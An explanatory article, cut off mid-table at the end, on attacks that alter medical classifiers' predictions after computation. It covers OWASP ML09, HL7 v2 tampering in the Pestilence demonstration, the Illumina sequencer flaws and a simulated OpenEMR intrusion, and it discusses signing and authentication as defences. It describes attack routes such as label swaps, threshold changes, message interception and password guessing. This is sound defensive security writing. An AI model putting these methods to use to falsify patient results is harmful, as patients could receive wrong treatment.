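# Output integrity attacks on medical classifiers: how correct predictions are altered before they reach the clinician, and how authentication and signing prevent it

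## What an output integrity attack is

An output integrity attack alters a machine-learning model's result after the model has computed it, leaving the model and its input unchanged. In security, "integrity" means that nobody has changed the data without permission. In medicine the usual target is a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort cases into categories such as "disease" and "no disease". Even when the classifier works well, an attacker can change its prediction before it reaches the clinician, who then acts on a result the model did not produce. The simplest attack reverses a yes/no prediction, so that a patient with a collapsed lung appears on the screen as not having one.

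### From the score to the screen

The emergency department of Mardin Training and Research Hospital in Türkiye runs a commercial classifier called hChestXR on its chest X-rays. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared it with one emergency physician on 920 patients, using CT scans as the reference. The software looks for eight findings, among them pneumothorax (air that has escaped around a lung and let it collapse), and gives each a confidence score from 1 to 100. The manufacturer fixed the threshold at 50, so the software labels a finding positive if it scores above 50 and negative otherwise. It marks positive findings on the image, and if all eight are negative it outputs "No Findings". Physicians see the result in the viewer of the hospital's PACS, the archive for medical images, a median of four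 minutes after the X-ray.

The output path runs from the model's computation to the person or system that acts on the result. The software packs the result into a message, usually in DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images and the findings attached to them. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* lists the forms this can take: a second image whose pixel values mark the finding, a set of display instructions for the original image, a segmentation (an outline of the affected region), or a structured report. The message then crosses the hospital network, an archive stores it, and a viewer program fetches and displays it.

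Hospitals deliver model results to clinicians in different ways. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* describes a router that sends each scan both to the PACS and to a server that runs the models. The results go to a web application outside the clinical record. Clinicians open the application through a button in their viewer. The hospital in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* attaches the result as a second image behind the original X-ray and lists the highest score in a column of the PACS, so that radiologists can pick urgent cases first. *Bringing AI to the clinic* notes that the output may be a priority score, rather than a diagnosis, that changes the order in which radiologists read examinations. An attacker who lowers that score delays the reading without telling the radiologist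 anything false about the image.

An attacker can alter the result at four places on the path, and each calls for its own kind of access.

The earliest point at which an attacker can alter a prediction is in the serving software, the program that loads a trained model, receives inputs and returns predictions. Anyone who controls this software can change a score or label before it is put into a message, and every later system will treat the altered result as genuine. Gaining that control requires an administrator's account on the server, a flaw that lets an outsider run code there, or a management interface that doesn't check who is connecting.

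To alter a prediction in transit, an attacker needs a position on the network between two systems and a connection that does not detect changes. The attacker can then read and change what the systems send each other, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) recounts how researchers did this in 2018 to HL7, the message family that hospitals use to pass orders and results between systems.

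To tamper with a stored output, an attacker must be able to write to the archive, and some archives allow this to anyone who can reach them. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), which measures DICOM services reachable from the open internet, lists inserting false records and replacing existing ones among the attacks this exposure allows. An attacker can alter the output long after the model ran, and everyone who opens the record afterward sees the altered version.

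To alter a result at the display, an attacker needs control of the workstation, the viewer program or the web page that shows it. The stored record stays correct, so an auditor who looks only at the archive will find nothing wrong. According to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, not every PACS viewer supports structured AI results, and some systems still fall back on proprietary overlays or captured pictures. When the result is a picture of the words "No Findings", other software has very little to check against the source.

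### The OWASP entry

The name of the attack comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023), a draft at version 0.3, lists it as ML09. In this attack, an attacker "aims to modify or manipulate the output" of a model, either to change the model's behaviour or to harm the system around it. The reference to the model's behaviour is a little loose, because if the attacker leaves the model untouched, only the systems and people that rely on its output behave differently.

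In OWASP's example for the entry, an attacker gains access to the output of a hospital's disease-diagnosis model and alters it, so that patients receive wrong diagnoses and wrong treatment, leading to further harm and possibly death. OWASP lists the possible attackers as outsiders or insiders with access to the model's inputs and outputs, and third parties who want a particular outcome. They exploit missing authentication and authorisation, inadequate validation of inputs and outputs, and too little monitoring and logging to notice tampering.

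Six countermeasures follow:

- digital signatures and secure hashes, to verify that results are authentic
- secure protocols such as TLS between the model and the interface that displays its results
- validation of the results, to catch unexpected or manipulated values
- tamper-evident logs of all inputs and outputs
- regular software updates
- monitoring and auditing of results and of the traffic between model and interface

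OWASP's countermeasures are not equally useful against a reversed result. Validation will stop a score of 140 on a scale that ends at 100, but it will accept a false "no pneumothorax" because that is a valid value. Logs and audits help after the event, perhaps after the patient has gone home. Updates repair known flaws in a program but do little for a product that was never designed to check identities. Oddly, OWASP lists missing authentication and authorisation first among the weaknesses but does not list access control as a separate countermeasure.

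The entry also gives risk scores: exploitability 5 (easy), detectability 3 (moderate) and technical impact 3 (moderate). OWASP warns that the chart is only a sample based on its one scenario, and that the actual risk depends on the circumstances of each system. The scores are unsuitable for a hospital's risk assessment because they don't match the severity of the scenarios. The technical impact is 3 for a scenario in which patients may die. The next entry, on model poisoning, has the same scores for a scenario about misread bank cheques, and data poisoning, whose first example is a spam filter, has a technical impact of 4.

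### Attacks that resemble it

A trained model *f* takes an image *x* and computes a result *f(x)*. An output integrity attack leaves *x* and *f* alone and alters the result after the model computes it. Better-known attacks on machine learning target *x* or *f* instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes evasion attacks, which modify the input into an "adversarial example" that looks much like the original but makes the model predict what the attacker wants. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, so that *f* learns something wrong. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model and its parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights).

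One practical way to tell them apart is to run a clean copy of the approved model on the exact input the installed model received.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the clean copy returns |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | The input | The same wrong result |
| Data poisoning | The training data | The same wrong result, because the approved model learned it |
| Changed weights | The installed model | The original prediction; the installed weights differ from the approved ones |
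| Output integrity attack | The result after computation | The original prediction; the installed weights match the approved ones |

The test assumes that the attacker did not tamper with the model before its approval and that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

Two terms are easily mistaken for output integrity attacks. Vassilev and colleagues use "label flipping" for a kind of data poisoning in which the attacker can change only the training labels, not a finished prediction. "Model inversion" is even less related, despite its name, because the attacker is after private data. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, or BIML (2020), records two uses of the phrase in its risk analysis of machine-learning systems: learning about the training data by querying the model, and recovering a secret input from a public output, such as inferring details of a medical record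 from the drug dose a model recommends. OWASP's entry on model inversion adds to the confusion with an example in which an advertiser trains a bot detector and uses it "to reverse the predictions" of the detector on an advertising platform. The advertiser gets bots past the platform's detector by making them look human, which is much closer to an adversarial input because no prediction is altered on its way to the recipient.

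### Cases near the boundary

If an attacker raises the threshold in a classifier like the one at Mardin from 50 to 90, a pneumothorax that scores 80 is reported as negative, while one that scores 97 is still reported as positive. This fits the definition of an output integrity attack because the network computes the same scores as before and the alteration happens between the score and the label. It seems most useful to count the threshold as a setting of the serving software, because a check of the weights would not detect the change and the defender has to look elsewhere. One could argue instead that the threshold is part of the model, since the manufacturer fixed it as part of the product. BIML lists the general case as a separate risk, because someone who can secretly adjust such settings after the evaluation is complete can control the system's behaviour. After the change, the published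 sensitivity (the share of diseased patients a test flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) no longer describe the system in use. The flag rate (the share of all patients reported as positive) also falls, though perhaps only slightly.

Swapping the labels in a classifier's label file is a clearer example of an output integrity attack. Many classifiers return positions in a list, and a small separate file gives each position a name, such as "no disease" for position 0 and "disease" for position 1. If an attacker exchanges the two names, every result is reversed, even though the model's weights are unchanged. In a product with eight independent findings, exchanging "pneumothorax" and "fracture" would report each of those findings under the other's name. *CheckNet* (2019), a scheme for running models on devices that their user does not trust, addresses a similar attack,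 in which an adversary changes the predicted class by swapping the highest output value with another. It retrains the model with many more outputs than classes (20 for a three-class problem in its example). These outputs carry several shuffled copies of the answer, which the receiver compares.

A clinician reads a result as a claim about a particular patient's image, so a "positive" attached to the wrong patient is false even if the model's output is unchanged. *Interactive Multimedia Reporting Technical Considerations*, a white paper on radiology reports, holds that a reader must be able to know that an algorithm made an observation, which source data it used and how it derived the result. On that view, the patient and the image are part of the result, and deliberately moving a result to another patient is an output integrity attack. A clerk or a faulty interface can cause the same harm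 by accident, without an attacker. A defence that protects only the word "positive" will miss both the deliberate and the accidental swap.

Tampering with the code that prepares a model's input is an attack on the input, not an output integrity attack. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models that run on phones and similar devices, reports a study in which attackers inserted code that changed image parameters during preprocessing. They succeeded against 81.56% of 320 apps without any knowledge of the models. Such an attacker changes neither the weights nor the output, and needs access similar to that of an attacker who tampers with the serving software. But because the model computes its result from an altered input, the result is already wrong when the model produces it, and protecting it afterward cannot correct it.

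### Whether this is an AI attack at all

OWASP has classified the attack in two places. Its AI Exchange, a larger guide to AI security, has no separate entry for it in *Runtime conventional security threats*. Compromised input or output logic appears there under "direct runtime model poisoning", an entry mostly about changing a model's parameters in the live system. The recommended control is conventional security, such as protection against a man-in-the-middle attack. The heading is a poor fit because an attacker who rewrites a message doesn't poison a model. The reasoning behind the page is still sound, since an AI system is an IT system, and a message that anyone on the network can rewrite is an old problem with known solutions.

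Other taxonomies leave out output integrity attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. In *SoK*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 109 papers on the security and privacy of healthcare AI, about 39% of them on adversarial examples. They list six capabilities that an attacker may have, from control of the training data to access to the model's explanations. Changing a result after computation, the most direct way to manipulate a prediction, is not among the six, even though they say that dishonest practitioners might manipulate model outputs to justify unnecessary tests. The 106 US healthcare workers whom Chang and colleagues surveyed found it plausible that outside organisations would manipulate AI predictions.

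Older work does include attacks on the output. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) described a machine-learning system as a pipeline that collects data, processes them, computes an output and passes it to someone who acts on it. They noted that attackers can tamper with the output as well as with the data or the model. BIML called an attack on the output the second most obvious direct attack on such a system, most commonly carried out by someone between the output and its receiver, although its own map of known attacks lists manipulation attacks only on data, input and model. BIML also argued that because models are sometimes opaque and people may use their output with little scrutiny, the attacker "may have an easy time hiding in plain sight".

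The strongest reason not to treat these attacks as ordinary IT security is that a prediction often has no independent value to compare it with when someone reads it. A bank balance can be checked against a ledger and the customer's receipts, but a prediction is requested because nobody knows the answer yet. At Mardin the AI result arrived after a median of 4 minutes, while the CT scan followed the X-ray by a median of 73 minutes, and its report took longer still. Until then the physician had only the X-ray and the patient's clinical picture to go on. On the X-rays alone, without clinical information, the physician whom Damar and Yaman tested found 50.8% of the pneumothoraces and the software found 90.8%. In 47.7% of the confirmed cases only the software detected the pneumothorax, and a reversed result would hurt those patients most.

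A disagreement between the physician and the software would not reveal the attack either. The software missed 42% of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases without any tampering, so a physician who sees oedema when the AI result is negative could reasonably blame the model. Even the researchers could not access scores of 50 or below, so a negative result came with no score that might have looked odd.

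Altered results are hard to spot in diagnostic testing generally, not only in AI. A blood test also reports something nobody knew beforehand, so a changed potassium value is just as hard to notice. In one respect a model is even easier to check than a blood sample, since the hospital can keep the image and run the model on it again later. The argument doesn't call for new kinds of defence either, and the AI Exchange is right about the controls. But the controls matter more when the reader has nothing to compare the result with, because the hospital cannot count on the reader to notice when they fail.

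### The controls in question

Authentication means checking who or what is making a request or sending a message. People prove their identity with passwords or cards, and machines prove theirs with secret keys or certificates, which are digital identity documents issued by a trusted party. Without authentication, any computer that can reach the system can use it as if it were authorized, which is called unauthenticated access.

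The next step, authorisation, is checking whether an authenticated party may do what it requests. An X-ray machine needs to add images to the archive but does not need to delete findings, and a viewer only needs to read. If the archive lets every authenticated machine do everything, an attacker who takes over even the least important one can rewrite results.

A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Changing "positive" to "negative" in a report produces a completely different hash. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can change both the report and the hash stored with it can replace the hash with one that matches the altered report. A hash protects a result only if its reference copy is stored where the attacker cannot change it.

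A message authentication code closes that gap by mixing a secret key, shared by the sender and receiver, into the computation. The sender attaches the code, and the receiver computes it again and compares the two. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid code for an altered result. Because every key holder can produce valid codes, including the receiver, the code does not establish which of them wrote the message. If ten hospital systems share one key, an attacker who breaks into any of them and obtains the key can forge results that all ten will accept.

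A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed the data and that nothing has changed since it was signed. A viewer can therefore verify a result without being able to forge one. However, if an attacker flips the label before the server signs it, the false result will have a valid signature.

TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, encrypts a network connection, detects changes in transit and authenticates one or both ends. On the web, usually only the server proves its identity. Between hospital machines, it makes sense to require proof from both, because otherwise the archive could accept a secure connection from an unauthorized machine. TLS also protects data only while it is moving across a connection. A result that travels from the model server to a router, then to the archive and on to a viewer,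 crosses three connections, and using TLS on all three doesn't protect the result while it is held in the router or the archive.

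## Laboratory results changed on the way to the patient record

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2018, physicians Christian Dameff and Jeff Tully and computer science student Maxwell Bland, all from the University of California, showed a program that changes laboratory results between the laboratory and the patient record. They named it Pestilence and did not release it. The attack involved no machine-learning model, but it is relevant to classifiers because hospitals send many kinds of results in the same message format, HL7 v2, which has the same weaknesses whether a blood analyser or a neural network produced the value.

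### The Pestilence demonstration

The team ran the attack on a test bed rather than in a working hospital. According to UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018), they built the test bed from laboratory devices, computers and servers and ran blood and urine tests on it. They intercepted the results, changed them and sent the changed versions to a medical records system. Bland automated the attack so that it could handle large amounts of data. According to Threatpost's report on the talk (2018), the results came from urinalysis machines and blood gas machines, which measure the acidity of blood and the gases dissolved in it.

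The two accounts place the attacker slightly differently. UC San Diego puts the attacking computer between the laboratory machine and the records system. Threatpost puts it between the laboratory information system (the database where a laboratory keeps its orders and results) and the interface engine, a program that routes messages among the hospital's systems. The difference would matter to an investigator, because comparing the laboratory's database with the patient record will expose a change only if the attacker made it after the result left the database. If the attacker changed the result earlier, both hold the same false value, and only the analyser's own memory can show the true one.

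UC San Diego describes two ways normal blood results were altered. One made the patient appear to have diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe complication of diabetes in which a shortage of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. A physician who trusted that result would order an insulin drip, which could put a healthy patient into a coma or kill them. The other made the patient's potassium look extremely low. Physicians treat low potassium by giving potassium through a vein, and too much can stop the heart, as Dameff told the journalist Marty Graham.

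An attacker who wants to fake ketoacidosis convincingly has to change several results so that together they show high blood sugar, acidic blood, and ketones in the blood or urine. This takes clinical as well as computing knowledge. UC San Diego presents that combination as the new part of the work, since other researchers had already published the underlying weaknesses. A finger-prick test at the bedside could still expose a consistent forgery, because it measures the patient's blood sugar within seconds on a separate device.

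Graham writes that the attack went undetected, on a test bed that nobody was guarding. The demonstration showed that a records system will accept altered results, and Dameff called the attack "rather trivial technically". The team did not test how hard it would be for an outsider to reach the right position on a real hospital's network.

### What an HL7 v2 result message contains

HL7 v2 dates from the late 1980s, and its messages are lines of readable text. Each line, called a segment, starts with a three-letter code, and vertical bars separate its fields. *HL7Magic*, the security company WithSecure's account of testing medical devices, explains the segments that open most messages. The first is a header with the sending application, the time and the message type, and a later one identifies the patient. A result message then has a segment for the test and one or more for the findings. The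 table shows an invented potassium result beside an invented classifier result in the same format.

| Segment | Potassium test | Chest X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MSH, message header | From the laboratory system, 10:42, type "result" | From the AI server, 10:42, type "result" |
| PID, patient | Name, date of birth, patient number | Name, date of birth, patient number |
| OBR, request | Blood potassium | AI reading of chest X-ray |
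| OBX, observation | 4.1 mmol/L, normal range 3.5 to 5.0, no warning flag | Pneumothorax: positive, flagged as abnormal |

A classifier's result is, if anything, easier to falsify convincingly than a lab value. A false potassium value has to be plausible for a living patient and fit the other blood values, whereas an attacker can reverse a classifier's result by substituting the opposite word and changing the flag to match. Dameff told Graham that the team could have changed radiology results too. If a hospital delivers AI findings only as DICOM objects, an attacker can't change them this way, but the radiologist's written report, which may rely on them, usually still travels as HL7 v2.

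Without added protection, a receiver cannot verify who sent a message. The header names the sending application, but this is ordinary text that the sender can set to any name. WithSecure explains that HL7 v2 does not require authentication before a message, so any device on the same network can send one to any receiver it can reach. Version 2.6 added an optional segment for user credentials, though WithSecure considers it too complex for many hospitals to adopt. The segment would not have stopped Pestilence, because it does not tie the proof of the user's identity to the values in the message. An attacker between the sender and receiver could change the potassium value and leave the credentials intact.

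The receiver cannot detect a change either, because the usual transport for HL7 v2 marks where each message starts and ends but adds nothing computed from its contents. WithSecure says that other medical protocols make tampering harder by attaching a checksum (a short number calculated from the data). This overstates the protection, because an attacker who rewrites the message can recalculate the checksum, as with a hash. The sender cannot detect the change from the receiver's acknowledgement, which shows that a message arrived and whether the receiver could process it, but doesn't repeat the values for comparison.

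TLS with certificates on both systems closes both gaps for a single connection. HL7 v2 allows this but does not require it.

### How common unprotected traffic still is

*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* reports the most recent large count, an October 2025 internet scan that found 917 HL7 services on 897 machines. The researchers sent each service a query about an invented patient to avoid disturbing real records. Only two accepted a TLS connection. None showed any sign of using the credentials segment, and 14 replied in a way that suggested they check the names of the sender or receiver, which is a weak safeguard because such names are not secret. TLS was more common among DICOM services, at 4.6%, and among services using FHIR, HL7's newer web-based standard, at 33.4%.

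The researchers conclude that an attacker could probably manipulate data on almost all of the 917 services. They did not test this, for ethical reasons, but reasonably inferred it from the design of HL7 v2, which exists mainly to push data into other systems. The finding on authentication is a little less certain than the one on TLS, because the test query used version 2.5.1, which predates the credentials segment, and many services returned replies with no explanatory text.

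The number of real hospital systems among the 917 is also uncertain. After the researchers warned operators across all three standards, 26 replied, and 13 of those volunteered that their system was a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers. The scan also missed some genuine systems because it ran from one location and covered a limited set of ports (the numbered entry points of a machine). Four weeks after the warnings, the number of exposed HL7 machines had fallen by only 3.7%.

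Of the 897 HL7 machines, 483 also exposed a DICOM service. The researchers attribute this to products such as PACS, which often have both interfaces. If a hospital uses AI on its images, one such machine could therefore give an attacker access to both the stored findings and the messages that report them.

Most HL7 v2 traffic stays inside hospitals, where an internet scan cannot count it, and the evidence there is older and rougher. *Pestilential Protocol*, the abstract of the 2018 Black Hat talk by Bland, Dameff and r3plicant (Tully's pseudonym), described HL7 as frequently running in plain text across flat networks, which have no internal barriers. WithSecure reported in 2023 that some devices have an encryption setting but that it is usually off by default. The 2025 scan adds weak indirect evidence, since a service that does not offer TLS to the internet is unlikely to offer it within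 the hospital network. But operators who leave such a service exposed are probably less careful than most, so the share without TLS may be lower among services that are not exposed.

Specialists disagree about how much protection internal traffic needs. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks* argues that an expired certificate could cut the connection between medical devices, and that encryption inside a hospital may not be worth that risk. Its main advice is to keep these systems off the internet. Dameff told Graham that many hospitals already confine HL7 to their own networks in the mistaken belief that it is safe there. On altered results, Dameff has the better case, because the Pestilence attacker works from inside the network. Taking the receiving system off the internet removes one way in but leaves others, such as an infected workstation.

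There is little sign so far that attackers are searching for HL7 systems in bulk. The same researchers ran their own decoy from November 2024 to August 2025, and strangers probed its DICOM service between 4 and 22 times a day but never contacted its HL7 services. This result doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who has already chosen a hospital or a patient, and the UC San Diego researchers thought high-profile patients were more likely targets for this kind of attack.

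### DNA sequencers that needed no login

If a laboratory instrument accepts commands without checking who sent them, an attacker can change its results without intercepting data between two systems. In April 2023 two US agencies warned of such a weakness in the Universal Copy Service, a program on Illumina DNA sequencing instruments. Laboratories use some of these instruments to diagnose genetic conditions.

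*Illumina Universal Copy Service*, an advisory from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes two flaws in the program. Some versions listened for connections on every network address the instrument had, including those that other machines could reach. CISA gave this flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, which assumes an attacker who connects over the network with no account and no help from a user. The second flaw gave the program more privileges than it needed, so code that an attacker uploaded could do anything on the instrument.

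CISA's entry for the second flaw describes an unauthenticated attacker running code remotely, but the score of 7.4 is for an attacker with physical access and a low-level account. The scorers probably rated the second flaw on its own, and the first flaw is probably what makes it reachable over the network. On instruments with both flaws, an attacker needed only network access. Depending on how the customer had connected the instrument, that access was possible from the internet or only from inside the laboratory.

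CISA lists the consequences as changes to settings, configurations, software or data, without mentioning patient results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses patient results in a letter to health care providers. *Illumina Cybersecurity Vulnerability Affecting the Universal Copy Service Software May Present Risks* (2023) warns that instruments intended for clinical diagnosis could give no results, incorrect results or altered results. Neither the FDA nor Illumina had received any report of an attack. Illumina itself had reported the flaws to CISA and released a patch. In July 2023 the FDA classed the company's action as a Class II recall. *Class 2 Device Recall NextSeq 550Dx Instrument* (2023), the FDA's record for one of the instruments, lists that recall as completed.

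Neither notice concerns machine learning, but an attacker with full control of a sequencer is in the same position as one who controls a classifier's serving software. The attacker could replace a finished result, which would be an output integrity attack if a model had produced the result, or interfere with the analysis itself. In both cases, TLS would deliver the false result intact.

### False glucose readings before the model runs

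*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, University of British Columbia, 2024) examines a system that uses a machine-learning model to help people with diabetes decide how much insulin to take. As in Pestilence, the attacker sits on a communication link, but this link leads into the model. A sensor on the body measures blood glucose and sends the readings over Bluetooth to a phone app. The app passes them to the model in the cloud, which predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app uses that prediction to suggest an insulin dose or send one to a pump.

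The attacker changes the sensor readings on the Bluetooth link so that the model predicts high glucose for a patient whose level is normal or already low. The patient then gets insulin they do not need, like the victim of Pestilence's false ketoacidosis. Elnawawy and colleagues assumed the attacker could read other data on the phone, such as meals and insulin doses, but change only the sensor readings. They kept the false readings at levels that occur in real patients. The table gives the share of cases in which the model wrongly predicted high glucose, from the patient least affected by the attack to the most affected.

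| True glucose level | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

The attack worked less well after meals because the threshold for "high" is then 180 mg/dL instead of 125, so the false readings had to differ more from the true ones. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that some patients were harder to attack because their richer histories had produced more robust models. A model's robustness would not hinder an attacker who changed the prediction after the model had made it, so the success rate would not vary from patient to patient.

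These figures come from a simulation on public records of six patients. The commercial app's model is confidential, so the researchers used a published one. For the Bluetooth interception, they relied on weaknesses others had already demonstrated. They knew of no real attack on such a system.

Because this attack targets the input, protection has to start at the sensor so that the app can detect substituted readings.

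A year later, members of the same group published *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025), which calls feeding false data to a working model the easiest kind of attack to carry out and the hardest to detect. That may be true among attacks on models, but rewriting an unprotected HL7 v2 result is easier because the attacker does not have to work out how the model will respond. Mitra and colleagues judged 11 of 15 FDA-approved devices susceptible to false input, but they based that number on matching published attacks to known weaknesses in connected equipment, not on attacking the devices. One of the 15 is MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer, and they list the PACS server as its possible entry point. Someone able to write to that archive could change the mammogram before the software reads it or, if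 the hospital also stores the finding there, change the finding afterwards.

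## Heart diagnosis records altered in a simulated hospital system

Even if a result reaches the patient record intact, anyone who can write to the database behind the record can still change it. In *Attacking and Defence Pathways for Intelligent Medical Diagnosis System (IMDS)*, He, Suxo Camacho and colleagues tested whether an attacker could gain that access starting from a records system's login page. They installed version 5.0.1.3 of OpenEMR, an open-source program that healthcare providers use for patient records, scheduling and billing, on one virtual machine and used another on the same private network for the attack. They added what they call a cardiac diagnosis component to OpenEMR and loaded it with ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2017, a public competition. The tester's goal was to change a patient's heart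 record.

### What the added component did

The component stored ECG data in a new database table and drew the recordings as graphs on the patient's page, but it did not classify anything. A passage headed "Classification of Heart Diseases" lists types of arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm) so that the tester could make a medically meaningful change, but it describes no program that classifies ECGs. He and colleagues leave a system that detects and classifies arrhythmias to future work.

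The tester therefore altered a stored recording, not a prediction. If a model took its ECGs from that table, the same change would be an attack on the model's input. Altering the table would be an output integrity attack if it held the model's finished labels.

### From the login page to the stored record

He and colleagues report four weaknesses, named after categories in OWASP's list of common web application flaws.

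- **Broken authentication.** OpenEMR put no limit on login attempts. An automated guessing tool found the administrator's account, whose user name and password were the same obvious word.
- **Broken access control.** After a login, a website gives the browser a cookie, a value that identifies the user on every later page. The tester copied the administrator's cookie to another computer, where an ordinary user was logged in, and that user gained the administrator's rights.
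- **Security misconfiguration.** A page for uploading files stated that it took only images and PDFs, but it accepted a program, which the server then ran. This gave the tester control of the server from another machine.
- **Components with known flaws.** Somebody had already published an attack on a flaw in OpenEMR itself. It gave the same control, but only to someone with a valid user name and password.

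The tester was already logged in as the administrator, so the cookie test shows that a stolen cookie works, but not that an ordinary user can steal one. To steal it, as He and colleagues note, an attacker would need access to the administrator's computer or a way to trick its user.

An attacker needs only two of the four weaknesses. Either the guessed password or the copied cookie gives access to the website, and from there either the upload page or the published attack gives control of the server. On the server, the tester found a configuration file with the database's login details in plain text. The database password was blank, which was the default. The tester connected to the database and changed one patient's ECG from normal to one with arrhythmia, and OpenEMR displayed the altered version. The tester could have hidden a real arrhythmia the same way.

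The four listed weaknesses omit the readable file and the blank password, although the last step relied on both. These two may have mattered most, because an earlier scan had found the database's network service. If that service accepted connections from other machines, an attacker might not have needed the website.

The scan also found that most of the website directories it identified allowed unauthenticated access, meaning they opened without a login. The administrator's account was a separate problem, because OpenEMR required a login and the attacker guessed the password. To fix both, a hospital would need to require a login for every directory and replace the guessable password with a strong one. The two would also leave different traces, since a log would record the guessed login as the administrator's own. He and colleagues do not report any patient data in the open directories, and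 they used an account to reach the ECG.

### The proposed defences

He and colleagues propose a defence for each stage of the route. None is complete by itself.

| Stage | Proposed defence | What an attacker could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Two-factor authentication, a puzzle that blocks automated guessing, or a limit on failed attempts | A cookie copied after login |
| Session | One session per user, and a cookie tied to the browser or operating system version | A computer set up to look the same |
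| File upload | Accept only image files, and check their contents on both the website and the server | The published flaw |
| Published flaw | Restrict the two OpenEMR pages involved and disable commands from them | Other flaws in the same version |
| Database | A separate server that refuses remote connections and takes queries only through an authenticated internal interface | The web server, if the attacker controls it |
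| Stored record | A hash of each record, compared whenever the program displays it, with backups to restore the original | Write access to the stored hashes |

Of these defences, only the hash check would warn a clinician that someone had already changed a record. But He and colleagues would keep the hashes in another table of the same database, where an attacker who controls the database could replace them too. They mention updating the software, the obvious remedy for a published flaw, only in a longer list of general advice. They did not test any of the defences but planned to do so in a second round of attacks.

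### An old version on a private network

The experiment showed that an attacker could get from the login page to a stored record in this version of OpenEMR, as installed. He and colleagues chose OpenEMR partly because it is widely used, follows US security standards and holds a US certification for health software. None of this prevented the attack, so certification does not prove that a particular installation is safe.

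It is much harder to draw conclusions about real hospitals from this experiment. The missing limit on password guesses, the unchecked uploads and the published flaw came with the software, so a hospital running the same version unchanged would probably have had them too. But He and colleagues set up the system themselves, so its two bad passwords are not evidence of what passwords hospitals use. They did not count how many hospitals ran version 5.0.1.3, and later versions would need a new test. The attacking machine started on the same network as the server, so the experiment does not measure how hard it is to get onto that network. The tester changed only one record, and no clinician was asked to read it.

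### Two threat analyses on paper

*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) applies STRIDE, a Microsoft method for finding weaknesses in a system's design before anyone attacks the finished system. STRIDE checks each part of the system for six kinds of threat, including impersonation and tampering. The paper applies it to a healthcare provider that develops its own model. A central system sends patient data to the model and passes the predictions on to doctors and patients.

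Jaal and Bahsi found 18 threats, 10 of them conventional, such as unauthorized access, and 8 specific to machine learning. They conclude that the link between the model and the central system needs protection because the central system is user-facing and an attacker could take it over. However, in their example of a false diagnosis, the attacker changes a critical disease to "normal" by replacing the whole model.

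The master's thesis behind the paper, Jaal's *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (2024), does describe an output integrity attack, in which tampering with predictions feeds wrong information to the central system and can have severe consequences. The thesis's final list of threats omits this attack, and every entry for predictions is about stealing information on the model or its training data. This is probably because the list covers AI-related threats, and Jaal considers this one "not directly related to the model". Four outside experts reviewed the list and suggested additions that included insiders, human error and physical attacks, but apparently not altered predictions.

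The 2025 design also has a weakness that Jaal and Bahsi do not discuss. A monitoring program checks the model's accuracy using predictions it receives over a separate link. If an attacker altered only the predictions sent to the central system, the monitor would still report that the model was working properly while doctors read false results.

Jaal lists three authentication faults that let an attacker impersonate a program: predictable credentials, blank credentials and no authentication. The OpenEMR test system had all three. Its administrator password was predictable, its database password was blank, and its open directories required no authentication.

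Jaal and Bahsi do not rank their threats. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does, for a different kind of system: an assistant built on a large language model (LLM) that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The two analyses are not independent, since Bahsi co-wrote both and supervised Jaal's thesis. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran no attacks. They split each attacker's goal into steps and scored how easy each step is with a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 10-point severity scale that CISA used for the Illumina flaws:

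*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The four factors stand for how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a legitimate user must act. Nagaraja and Bahsi took the values from published flaws that resemble each step. They used the easiest step (the highest *E*) when an attacker could choose between steps, and the hardest (the lowest *E*) when one step had to follow another. They then added a fixed value for the harm, 3.60 for manipulated medical guidance, and rounded up.

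Four of the five routes to manipulated guidance have an *E* of 3.89 and a total of 7.5. The fifth, a man-in-the-middle attack on the web session, has an *E* of 2.22 and a total of 5.9. It causes the same harm and scores lower only because it is more complex. Weak authentication is one of the flaws that allow two of the higher-scoring routes, taking over a user's session with the assistant and giving false instructions to the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the assistant's tools.

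The rule about choosing the easiest step explains why repairing one weakness often achieves little. In the OpenEMR experiment, a strong administrator password would have left the copied cookie. Nagaraja and Bahsi get a similar result for the orchestrator:

| Controls on the orchestrator | Score |
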